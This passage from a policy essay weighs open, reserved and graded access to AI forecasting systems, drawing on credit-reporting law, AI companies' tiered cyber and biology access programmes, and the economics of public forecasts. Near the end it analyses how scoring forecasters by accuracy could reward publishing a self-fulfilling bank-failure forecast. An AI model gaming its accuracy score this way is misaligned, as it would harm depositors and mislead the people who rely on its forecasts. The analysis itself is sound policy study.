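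Much of this testing needs only the answers. Anyone with a list of old forecasts and outcomes can calculate a Brier score. Dominus, for example, needed no access to the systems to compare their scores with the market price. A government could therefore keep its forecaster to itself and still learn from outside critics, provided it published every forecast before the outcome was known. An agency that makes 200 forecasts and later releases only the best 50 will look more accurate than it is.

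Publishing forecasts works badly when nobody can score them soon, or ever. If a ministry makes vaccination compulsory because of a conditional forecast, nobody will find out what would have happened without the rule. Outsiders can still look for contradictions, but they need access to the system to ask their own questions. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that a levee will fail by 2035 and, when someone asks separately, a 20% chance that it will fail by 2040. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, because any failure by 2035 is also a failure by 2040. A tester can find this in two minutes, long before either date. Testers can also reword a question and see whether the answer changes.

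So the error argument supports publishing most forecasts and giving direct access to a fairly large and varied group of testers. It doesn't require open access, although that is the simplest way to get testers whom the agency did not choose. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is tend to agree on auditing and on safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal trouble when they test a product. Yet the US federal government had taken no concrete action on either.

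### Putting the same question as the decision-maker

The defendant Eric Loomis made a version of the fairness argument in a case the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Before sending him to prison, a judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the estimate's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to keep using the program but required written warnings about its limitations.

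Loomis wanted to see how the program worked. If it had been a forecaster built on a language model, seeing how it worked might not have helped him much, since even its developers cannot tell why it gave an answer by looking at the billions of numbers inside it. He would have gained more from being able to ask it the same question himself with one fact changed.

Suppose a council is deciding which houses to buy and demolish because of flooding. Its forecasting system gives one house a 35% chance of flooding within twenty years. The owner knows about a new drain that the council left out. She asks the system the same question with the drain included, and the answer falls to 12%. This gives her grounds for an appeal that an official can check. Without access to the system, she could only say that the number seemed too high.

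This is a powerful argument for giving her access to that system for that decision, but it doesn't support access for a hedge fund that wants to bet on the price of flood insurance. A council could address the argument by telling owners when it has used a forecast, showing them the exact question, and giving them a login that works for their own case until the appeal is over.

A right of access for the people a decision affects is close to open access when the decision affects everyone. A central bank's interest rate affects every borrower and saver, and a compulsory vaccine affects the whole population. War is the hard case because everyone has a stake in it, but a public answer about how the enemy will respond would also reach the enemy. Some countries already let security-cleared lawyers examine secret evidence on behalf of people who may not see it, and a similar representative could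 question the forecasting system for the public.

Equal access also may not make the contest equal. The council can afford to run hundreds of variants of its question, while the owner may not know which five to ask. The council should therefore have to disclose every variant it ran, including those whose answers favoured the owner.

### Why scarcity is a weak defence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They want society to deal with AI's risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, rather than through non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

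They developed the argument in reply to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson, a journalist, agreed with them that AI would change the job market slowly. But he thought AI's risks were unusual because even developers do not know what new abilities will emerge, and he thought this might justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that non-proliferation has been hard even for nuclear weapons. It has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it works as well as it does because a bomb needs a scarce material such as enriched uranium. The techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known. In their view, rivals can match the best systems within months.

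Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates production of the most advanced chips. That gives governments some control over who can train the largest models, but less over who can use a model that already exists. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

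They also expect the restrictions to grow. To keep capabilities scarce, a government would have to license releases, limit open-weight models, and perhaps restrict researchers' travel. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance how far they would go. The restrictions mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong, because a rule that stops a few criminals from using a tool also stops everyone else. And if non-proliferation is the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it when no other defence is ready.

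Two American attempts to restrict information went too far and were later scaled back. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The encryption comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects its user, while a list of the weakest electrical substations mainly endangers other people.

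By November 2026, AI had become far more capable, but the argument had not changed much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly, with highly capable models remaining widely available. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence. Jackson (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, likewise wants resilience at the centre of national AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

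Kapoor and Narayanan think governments prefer restriction, even if it will fail, because ordinary policymaking is difficult. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case, because a defence that the government is bad at building may not be ready when people need it.

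Their argument is also about what to rely on in the long run, so it does not show that a developer should open a system to everyone as soon as it is finished. They accept that restricting advanced AI may help for a short time, and that testing before release could give defenders a head start.

A short lead matters more when progress is faster. If the best systems double in capability every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Forethought expects something closer to the second case once AI automates AI research, so it fears delays that Kapoor and Narayanan regard as minor. AI Futures Project makes the same objection more bluntly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks the result will invalidate any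 calculation based on what AI cannot do.

In a passage quoted by a reader on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple software. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, treats this prediction as already false or soon to be. The prediction does look doubtful now that AI roughly matches the best human forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten reports that even a few top superforecasters no longer felt confident of beating the bots. But matching them doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because it was about clearly outperforming people. If AI does become much better than people at forecasting, sole control of the best system will be more valuable, which increases both the danger of a monopoly and the danger of letting an attacker use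 the system.

### Small groups who mean harm

Open access also gives the system to people who want to hurt others. Suppose one user in ten million would commit mass murder with the right help. A service with a hundred users will probably have none of these people, while one with a hundred million will have about ten. The danger from misuse grows with every new user, but most of the protection against a monopoly comes from the first few independent holders. Anyone who supports universal access as a way to prevent a monopoly has to explain why the later users are worth the extra risk.

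Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the obstacles that slow AI's effect on the economy do not slow its misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI. But they argue that information is only one part of an attack, and that society can defend against the other parts.

The history of computer security supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Programs that search software for flaws have far exceeded human ability for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they could run the programs with full access to their own systems. But the early internet did go through a rough period, when a fifteen-year-old could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect another, with schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed. They want AI-assisted security testing for those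 places, and rewards for experts who report flaws.

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, so supporters of open access would strengthen controls on these later steps. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to get past these controls to find gaps.

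The answer is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A hospital that learns of a software flaw can often fix it the same week, using the same tool that the attacker has. Nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly. Practical skill is also a weaker barrier if a forecast can spare an amateur much of the trial and error. Screening can still catch an attacker's order for DNA, but only if every supplier does it, including those abroad.

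The levee that a saboteur might attack falls somewhere between the two, because the town can ask the same question first and repair the weakest stretch. To do so, it needs money and engineers as well as the forecast. Open access gives both sides the answer on the same day, but the saboteur can act that night and the repair may take a year.

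## The case for grading access by user, purpose and consequence

Supporters of graded access want providers to set different limits for different users on the capabilities they can use, the questions they can ask and the answers they can get, under conditions stated in advance. A town and a saboteur who both ask about a levee, for example, need not get the same answer, or get it on the same day. Restricting the system to officials would shut out the saboteur but also the owner of a flood-prone house, while opening it to everyone would help both.

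### A service instead of a copy

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argued for keeping AI models on their developers' servers in *Structured Access* (2022). Anyone who downloads a model's files can copy and alter them. People who use the model through a service get limited access, which Shevlane compares to a keycard that opens only some of the rooms in a building.

He argues that releasing part of a model is a poor compromise. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the final piece of code it needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. The omission may have kept out less determined users, but it did not separate good uses from bad ones.

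A service gives the developer much finer control. When Shevlane was writing, OpenAI allowed some uses of its GPT-3 model, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. OpenAI could see what people typed and block those who broke these rules. A developer can also cap the number of questions, which makes it harder to train an imitation on the answers.

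A developer that discovers serious harm can also narrow or close a service, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. Shevlane's summary of his argument, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this ability to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them.

This works less well for forecasts, because a provider can't take back an answer, even if it refuses further questions. Shevlane distinguishes factual information from "how to" information. An owner can share some facts and withhold others, but instructions tend to serve good and bad uses alike. The chance that a bank will fail is close to a fact, so a provider can reasonably decide who sees it and when. A ranking of ways to make a virus spread is closer to an instruction, and the provider should give it only to people it would trust with every use.

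Shevlane acknowledges the criticism that structured access gives the developer power over everyone else, and that the developer may have a commercial reason to misuse it. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities, or a neutral third party could make the access decisions.

He also doubts that giving everyone a copy would share out power. Each user could use the model but would gain no say in how other people use it. Some tools also mainly help people who are already powerful. Handcuffs, for example, would mainly help the police even if everyone could buy them, because the police would still make the arrests.

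Shevlane suggests that structured access could even deny AI to governments that want it for political repression. For example, a forecasting company might refuse to tell an interior ministry where protests will start, whereas a rule based on public office would give the ministry access first. But the company would find it hard to refuse if the ministry could close it down.

Shevlane later co-founded Mantic, the forecasting company that has worked for the British government. He told AFP that some customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. His company therefore faces the kind of commercial pressure he had warned about.

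Later work treated access as a separate policy field. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide each access decision into who gets access, which part of the model they can reach, and what they can do with it. For example, an auditor of a forecasting system might rerun a question under different assumptions and read the reasoning, while a subscriber sees only the final percentage.

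They warn that loose access can let a dangerous model spread until it can't be recalled, while tight access can prevent good uses, concentrate power and delay safety research. They also concede that there is little evidence on what each kind of access lets people do, so they want companies to test models under different kinds of access and publish their criteria for extending or withdrawing access.

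### The credit score as a regulated forecast

American law has graded access to one kind of prediction for decades. The *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018), the Federal Trade Commission's edition of a law that Congress passed in 1970, defines a credit score as a number or category that a lender uses to predict, among other behaviour, how likely someone is to default. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows a credit bureau to provide a report on a person in listed circumstances "and no other", including lending, insurance, employment and court orders.

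When a woman applies for a car loan, the lender must identify itself to the credit bureau, certify why it wants her report and promise to use it for nothing else. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, the bureau must make a reasonable effort to verify a new customer's identity and stated uses. It must refuse to provide the report if it has good grounds to think the lender is lying.

If the lender turns her down because of the report, it must tell her so, give her any score it used and the main factors that lowered that score, and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. An employer generally has to send her a copy of the report before acting on it. She can also find out who obtained her report in the past year, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. Anyone who knowingly obtains a report under false pretences faces up to two years in prison.

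The law thus bases access on the transaction, not the user's rank. A bank can see the applicant's report to decide on her loan, but the bank's manager cannot look her up just because she is dating his brother. She can authorise a report on herself without an office or licence. The duties to notify and correct also address much of the fairness argument for open access, since the person affected learns about the prediction and can challenge the facts behind it.

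The credit-reporting model fits some forecasts much better than others. A credit report concerns one identifiable person, who can receive a notice and will often know that a listed debt isn't hers. A forecast about an epidemic concerns millions of people, none of whom can correct it from personal knowledge. People also want credit reports for fairly few reasons, but they might ask about a war for hundreds of reasons.

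Another weakness is that the law covers only certain sellers and reports. In December 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating data brokers as credit bureaus, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Withdraws Proposed FCRA Data Broker Rule* (2025). A Consumer Reports analyst objected that brokers sell sensitive information widely, including to scammers, according to The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers*. A law on forecasting could leave a similar gap if it covered specialist companies but not general chatbots that give the same probabilities.

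### How AI companies check identity and purpose

During 2026, AI companies wrote their own permissible-purpose rules for cybersecurity and biology. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. One of them, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, organisations supply their registration number, and all applicants describe the security work they want to do.

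Red Team Access lets organisations develop attack tools and try to break into systems with permission. An in-house team must name its leader, prove its experience and confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Up to 75 people can have access.

Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and is limited to 25 people. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government, and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. They must therefore show need as well as identity and purpose, and it would be sensible to require the same for forecasting. For example, a health ministry that can plan hospital beds from an ordinary forecast has no reason to receive a ranking of dangerous mutations.

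The programme bans some uses at every tier, including extortion, election interference and physical damage. Its rules therefore depend on who the user is, what the work is for and what harm could follow.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Its reviewers weigh identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals need a physical security key for Blue and cannot apply for Red.

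Whether a user can get help with advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login, depends almost entirely on having access to the Red tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the standard model completed 1.5% of these requests, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%. A specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%.

OpenAI's contract supports the checks by treating a false statement on the application as a material breach and requiring the customer to report when a true statement stops being true. Only staff with a valid need may use the service, and customers may not resell it without OpenAI's written consent. For GPT-Rosalind, its restricted biology model, OpenAI also wants each institution to designate a person accountable for safety and oversight. The model's first customers included Amgen and Moderna, according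 to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a lower tier that gives vetted organisations access to the company's mainline models for biological work.

Companies can also restrict the form of the answer. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer a finished result, such as a suggested repair. The customer cannot ask the model for an attack. A forecasting company could similarly tell a port how many quarantine beds to prepare without letting port staff query the system.

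These programmes show that checking identity and stated purpose is practical, at least for thousands of technical users with employers and certificates. They also support Shevlane's warning. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, and Anthropic can do the same to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies. Apart from the US government's part in Anthropic's top tier, the companies write the rules, apply them and decide whether they applied them correctly.

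### "What is the chance that this bank fails within a month?"

Suppose four people ask a forecasting system how likely a bank is to fail, and the answer would be 20%. A bank regulator asks because she may have to take the bank over. A depositor with $400,000 in the bank, more than deposit insurance covers, is deciding whether to move his money. A short-seller wants to bet against the bank by borrowing its shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. A journalist wants to publish the answer. The table shows how four plausible rules would treat them.

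| Rule | Regulator | Depositor | Short-seller | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role:** officials and licensed professionals may ask | Yes | No | Yes, with a fund manager's licence | No |
| **Purpose:** people with a reason on a list like the one in credit law may ask | Yes | Yes | Probably, as an investor | No |
| **Consequence:** no answers that could start a bank run | Yes | Yes if he asks alone, no if thousands ask | Only if the fund keeps the answer private | No |
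| **Timing:** officials now, everyone else after a month | Now | Too late to help | Too late to help | Late, but still useful |

The role rule favours the speculator over the saver, because fund managers need licences and depositors don't. Excluding licensed professionals would fix that, but then only the regulator among the four would get an answer.

The depositor fares better under the purpose rule. Credit law lets the federal deposit insurer obtain people's credit reports while preparing to take over a failing bank. Businesses can also obtain them for transactions that a consumer starts, and potential investors can use them to assess the risk of an existing loan. A list of permitted reasons for asking about banks could follow the same pattern. But credit law doesn't list journalism as a reason, so a close copy would exclude the journalist, who is the person most likely to tell the public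 that a regulator had ignored a warning.

Under the consequence rule, the right answer to one person depends on how many others are asking. Suppose the bank holds $10 billion in deposits and can pay out $1.5 billion in a day. One depositor can withdraw $400,000 without harming the bank. But the journalist's article could show the forecast to 5,000 depositors with the same amount by lunchtime. If they all withdraw their money, they ask for $2 billion and the bank fails, though it had an 80% chance of surviving the month.

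The provider also has to refuse consistently. If it declines to answer only when a bank is in danger, people will soon learn that a refusal means danger. It would therefore have to refuse questions about healthy banks too, even though the answers would have reassured their depositors.

The timing rule makes the forecast useless to the depositor and the short-seller, since the month has passed. The journalist loses the scoop but can still ask what the regulator knew and when. Credit law allows a similar delay. A federal agency investigating whether someone should have access to secrets can postpone telling that person about a damaging report if disclosure would endanger the inquiry. When the inquiry ends, the agency must give the person a copy, with any classified information removed.

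For this question, the best arrangement is probably to give the regulator the answer at once, log her request and publish both the forecast and the log after the month ends. This protects the bank from a run that the forecast might cause, and it lets outsiders check the regulator's conduct. The depositor bears most of the burden, because he leaves his money in the bank while the state knows that the bank has a one in five chance of being in trouble. If it fails, he has a good claim to compensation for his uninsured losses, though paying everyone in his position would be expensive and might encourage people to be careless about where they keep large sums.

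A question about the levee would need a different arrangement. The people living behind it could leave without making it more likely to break, so the case for telling them the answer at once would be much stronger.

### Objections to graded access

One objection is that checking users and their purposes takes time and money. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. An outbreak forecast would be of little use to a hospital that had to wait two weeks for it. Credit law avoids some delay by allowing a general certification, so a lender can state its purpose once instead of for every applicant. Hospitals could likewise qualify for access before an emergency.

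The expense also depends heavily on how many questions need checking. A public service that would need half a million auditors to read every question would need only 500 if one question in a thousand required human review. This assumes that software can pick out the right questions, which is disputed.

Any graded system will draw some lines that critics can call arbitrary, just as a legal drinking age does. A small security firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify for Red Team Access if its business registration is at least a year old, so a firm that registered eleven months ago has to wait. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. When a line is published, people at least know what they have to do. Vague criteria are a more serious problem, because an applicant can check the date on a registration but will struggle to prove an "ability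 to strengthen" cybersecurity in general.

The burden on small users is a stronger objection. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but not getting access. A support representative replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not support retries or appeals. This is only one person's account, and the researcher suspected a software bug. But OpenAI also states that staff cannot manually override verification results or give further details about decisions. OpenAI has separately apologised for an error that disrupted access to Daybreak. It told affected users to reapply, without promising to restore their access.

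Supporters of graded access reply that providers can make special arrangements for small users. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and accepts small testing firms that have at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for university laboratories, but only those in the United States.

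These measures help, but they still favour people with an institution behind them. A lone tester cannot meet the two-tester requirement, and a laboratory in Nairobi cannot use a plan for American universities. The most useful remedy would be to give rejected users a right to know the reasons and to appeal to someone outside the company. Credit law lets people dispute the contents of their credit reports, but the AI companies give rejected users no comparable right.

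The last objection is that people lie about their purposes. A short-seller can write "risk management" on the form, and that may be partly true. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its identity and purpose checks to prevent all misuse.

Requiring a statement of purpose still helps, because it turns a private intention into something an investigator can test. If a fund says it wants a forecast to protect its own deposits and then bets against the bank an hour later, its trading records contradict the statement. A law on forecasting could also copy the credit law's penalty for false pretences, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the forecast caused harm. A required statement works best against people with licences and assets to lose, and does little against a foreign intelligence service using a shell company. A provider that can only cancel a contract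 also has much less power than a court that can imprison someone. Questions that could help such an attacker should therefore require strict checks on the user as well as a statement of purpose.

### Five disputed questions

Supporters of reserved, open and graded access can share the same values and still disagree, because they expect different answers to five factual questions.

1. **Does publishing a forecast do more good than keeping it private?** If people mostly use warnings to protect themselves, the case for openness is strong. If warnings often cause runs, panics or attacks, there is more reason to limit or delay them.
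2. **Can anyone hold the permitted users to account?** Reserving a system for officials is much safer if auditors can see every question and punish abuse. If they can't, it gives those officials a private advantage.
3. **Do the people who choose the permitted users follow fair and stable criteria?** Reserved and graded access both depend on this. A gatekeeper who rewards friends would undermine either.
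4. **Can a provider tell dangerous questions from harmless ones?** Graded access needs this most. If users can easily disguise what they want, the provider has to judge the person asking or close the system to nearly everyone.
5. **How much better is the restricted system than what anyone else can get, and for how long?** If a free rival catches up in three months, a restriction buys little time for its cost. A large and lasting lead would make restriction more effective, but would also make a monopoly more dangerous.

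## Whether publishing forecasts does more good than keeping them private

Whether a forecast should be public depends largely on what people can do with it. A forecast that only helps people bet against each other doesn't increase their total output, but one that reaches farmers before they sow can increase the harvest. A forecast can also cause the event it predicts if it frightens people into acting at once.

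### Knowledge that only moves money around

The economist Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will later learn anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery is finding something that would otherwise stay unknown, such as the melting point of a new alloy. Forecasting companies mostly sell foreknowledge, which loses its value once the event has happened.

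In Hirshleifer's first example, people own corn and can trade it but cannot plant any. Next year each of them will receive 200 units if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims to next year's corn now, at 0.3 units of today's corn per unit payable in good weather and 0.5 per unit payable in bad weather. A man who secretly learns that the weather will be good sells his claim to the 80 units, which he knows is worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and uses them to buy claims to another 133 units in good weather. He will then receive 333 units next year instead of 200.

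If everyone learns the news at the same moment, nobody will buy the worthless claims. Prices change, and each person ends up with the same 200 units they would have had without the forecast. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast. The man's extra 133 units came from the neighbours who traded with him.

The informed speculator could make even more by putting all his wealth into good-weather claims and then announcing what he knows, which would push their price from 0.3 to 0.5. So speculators have a good reason to publish a forecast, but only after placing their bets.

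People may also spend far too much on information. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives breeders information worth $5. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will share the cost. Funds that pay to get the same forecast slightly sooner than their rivals are in much the same position. Governments have considered subsidising such information and taxing trades based on it, but Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) write that the welfare effects of these policies remain largely unexplored.

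### Two farmers and a forecast

Public foreknowledge can also do harm by destroying insurance. Suppose one farmer's crop yields 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, and her neighbour's crop does the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of income, a common way to express that the first 50 matters more than the second. If they agree to share the harvest equally, each gets 50 for certain, and a satisfaction of √50, or about 7.07.

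Suppose a perfect forecast comes out before they make the agreement. The farmer whose crop will succeed no longer has any reason to share, so she gets 100, with a satisfaction of 10, and her neighbour gets nothing. Before the forecast, each has an even chance of being the lucky one, so each expects a satisfaction of 5. A certain income of 25 would give the same satisfaction, so each farmer would give up as much as half of a secure 50 to stop the announcement. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people in general, if they can only trade, would pay someone who knows the future to keep quiet until they have traded.

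The loss is smaller when the forecast is less certain. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of a wet year, the farmers can still insure each other, but the one with the better prospects will insist on 80 and leave her neighbour with 20. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer expects a satisfaction of about 6.7. A forecast that arrives after they have signed an agreement to share does no damage, because they still have to share.

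Insurers could therefore protect their customers by closing sales before the season's forecast comes out. That works if the forecast has a publication date, but much less well if anyone can ask an AI forecaster on any day of the year, because there is then no date before which everyone knows equally little.

The result reverses when the farmers can change what they plant. If both hear the forecast before sowing and choose the right crop, each harvests 100 and has a satisfaction of 10. Even if the farmer with the wrong crop can harvest only 18 by switching late, each farmer's expected satisfaction before the forecast is about 7.12, slightly more than with insurance and no forecast. But the unlucky farmer ends up with 18 instead of 50, so people who never had the chance to agree to the gamble may reasonably object to it.

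The farmers do best if they sign the agreement, then hear the forecast, then sow. They then share 118 and get 59 each, provided that the one who has to switch is still willing to when half of the extra harvest goes to her neighbour.

Hirshleifer also showed why such a forecast may need to be public. In his version with planting, a farmer who alone knows that the weather will be good still plants for bad weather, because he can sell that crop in advance at the old price even though it will be worthless. Planting changes only when the news spreads and the price falls. This is a strong argument against giving a useful forecast to a few traders, since they may profit without anyone growing more food.

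### When people follow the public forecast too closely

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) studies people who, unlike Hirshleifer's farmers, care what their neighbours believe. For example, a hotel owner setting her prices for next summer wants them to suit the number of tourists who will come, but also to stay close to what other hotels charge.

In the model, each person gives a weight of *r* to matching others and 1 − *r* to being right. Everyone sees the same public forecast and has some private evidence of their own. Morris and Shin use α for the precision of the public forecast and β for the precision of each person's private evidence, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors.

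Suppose people combine a public forecast of precision α with private information of precision β. Someone who cares only about the truth gives the public forecast a weight of α/(α + β). People who also want to match each other give it a larger weight, α/(α + (1 − *r*)β), where *r* is how much they care about matching. If the two sources are equally precise and *r* is 0.75, the weight is 80% instead of 50%.

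This can happen even when everyone reasons well. Suppose the public forecast is for 10% more tourists, while the hotel owner's own bookings suggest 2%. Her rivals have seen the forecast but not her bookings, so she expects their estimates to be closer to 10% than hers is. They reason about her in the same way, and each further step of guessing what the others expect moves prices closer to the forecast.

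Matching others is zero-sum in this model, so society gains only when people's actions are close to the truth. An error in private evidence affects one person, but an error in the public forecast affects everyone, and everyone gives that forecast too much weight. Morris and Shin found that making the public forecast more precise lowers welfare only if α < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)β. This requires *r* to be above 0.5, meaning that people care more about matching others than about being right.

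Many readers took this as a case for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the formula supports openness. The right-hand side is at most β/8, which it reaches when *r* is 0.75. Extra precision can therefore do harm only if the variance of the public forecast's errors is more than eight times that of the errors in an individual's own evidence. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any one firm does.

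Morris, Shin and Tong's rejoinder, *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that deciding whether to publish a forecast at all is different from deciding whether to improve one that is already public. Publishing a forecast lowers welfare, compared with publishing none, if α < (2*r* − 1)β. When *r* is 0.75, that threshold is β/2, four times as high as Svensson's, and it approaches β as *r* approaches 1.

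The table shows this calculation for *r* = 0.75. The last column gives the average squared distance between what people do and what would be right given the truth, scaled so that it equals 1 when nothing is published.

| Precision of the public forecast compared with each person's own evidence | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0% | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 33% | 1.33 |
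| One half | 67% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 80% | 0.68 |
| Four times | 94% | 0.22 |

An AI forecaster that matches superforecasters probably has much better information about a foreign election or the price of oil than most people who would read its forecast. In the model, publishing forecasts on questions like these is clearly better than keeping them private. Svensson adds that complete silence is rarely an option, since some public information always exists. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people reason about each other in fewer steps than the model assumes, which weakens the overreaction.

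The case for publishing is less clear where AI forecasters are poor or the audience is well informed. Merrill, Lee and Karger found that more capable models did worse on fast-growing series, which is a reason for caution about epidemic forecasts. A hospital doctor who has seen forty patients this week may have better information about a local outbreak than the published forecast provides, and that information would be wasted if she ignored it in order to plan like every other hospital.

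### What the crowd knows together

Morris and Shin mention a complication that Svensson's reply does not remove. Sometimes an accurate average matters more than each person's accuracy, for instance when a country needs the right total number of hospital beds. Private errors tend to cancel out, but an error in the public forecast pushes everyone who relies on it in the same direction.

Suppose 100 hospitals each have independent evidence that is as precise as the public forecast, and *r* is again 0.75. Without the forecast, the squared error of their average is 0.01. With it, every hospital gives the forecast a weight of about 80%. This makes each hospital more accurate but raises the squared error of the average to about 0.64, so their total is much further off.

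Real evidence is seldom so independent. If the hospitals have all read the same news reports, their errors will not cancel out, and the public forecast will do less harm. Still, the example shows why it can make sense to collect people's own estimates before showing them anyone else's, as Metaculus does when it hides its combined forecast when a question first opens.

Publishing a forecast can do harm when it repeats a misconception that its readers already hold. Morris and colleagues describe two people with the same misconception and a central bank with two sources, one of which also contains it. If the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources, the average squared error is 0.39. If it discards the contaminated source and publishes an estimate only half as precise, the error is 0.35. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the misconception affects the bank's source half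 as strongly. On that assumption, publishing the best estimate is clearly better, with an error of 0.20.

AI forecasters are vulnerable to this because they search the same web pages as their users, and many also look at market prices. As more traders use AI, those prices will increasingly incorporate other AI systems' forecasts. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank that shapes opinion too successfully may look to the market for guidance and see "merely its own reflection". A forecasting company could make the same mistake if it treated agreement with the market as independent confirmation of its forecasts.

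Published forecasts may also lead people to stop gathering information themselves. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) analyses a model in which people gather less precise information of their own when public information is more precise. This saves them money, which is a benefit if the public forecast is good. But if a town dismisses its river inspectors because an AI forecaster reads the gauges, it has no one to notice when a gauge is broken.

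### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In the examples so far, publishing a forecast has changed what people do without changing the event itself, as with rain, which falls whether or not anyone predicts it. But publishing a forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because depositors who expect it may withdraw their money.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If a forecaster publishes 20%, some depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 60%. If the forecaster publishes 60% instead, more depositors leave and the chance rises to 98%. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is 98%, even though the bank would probably have survived if the forecaster had published nothing.

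Accuracy scores reward the wrong choice here. An accurate forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and an accurate forecast of 98% has one of about 0.02, where lower is better. A company whose business depends on its track record would therefore do better by publishing the 98% forecast, which ruins the bank. The company may not intend to do this, but anyone who trains or selects forecasters by their scores on events they can influence should worry about this incentive.

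A forecast that a bank will fail does little harm until enough depositors have seen it, because a bank that can easily pay one worried depositor may be unable to pay 5,000 on the same day.

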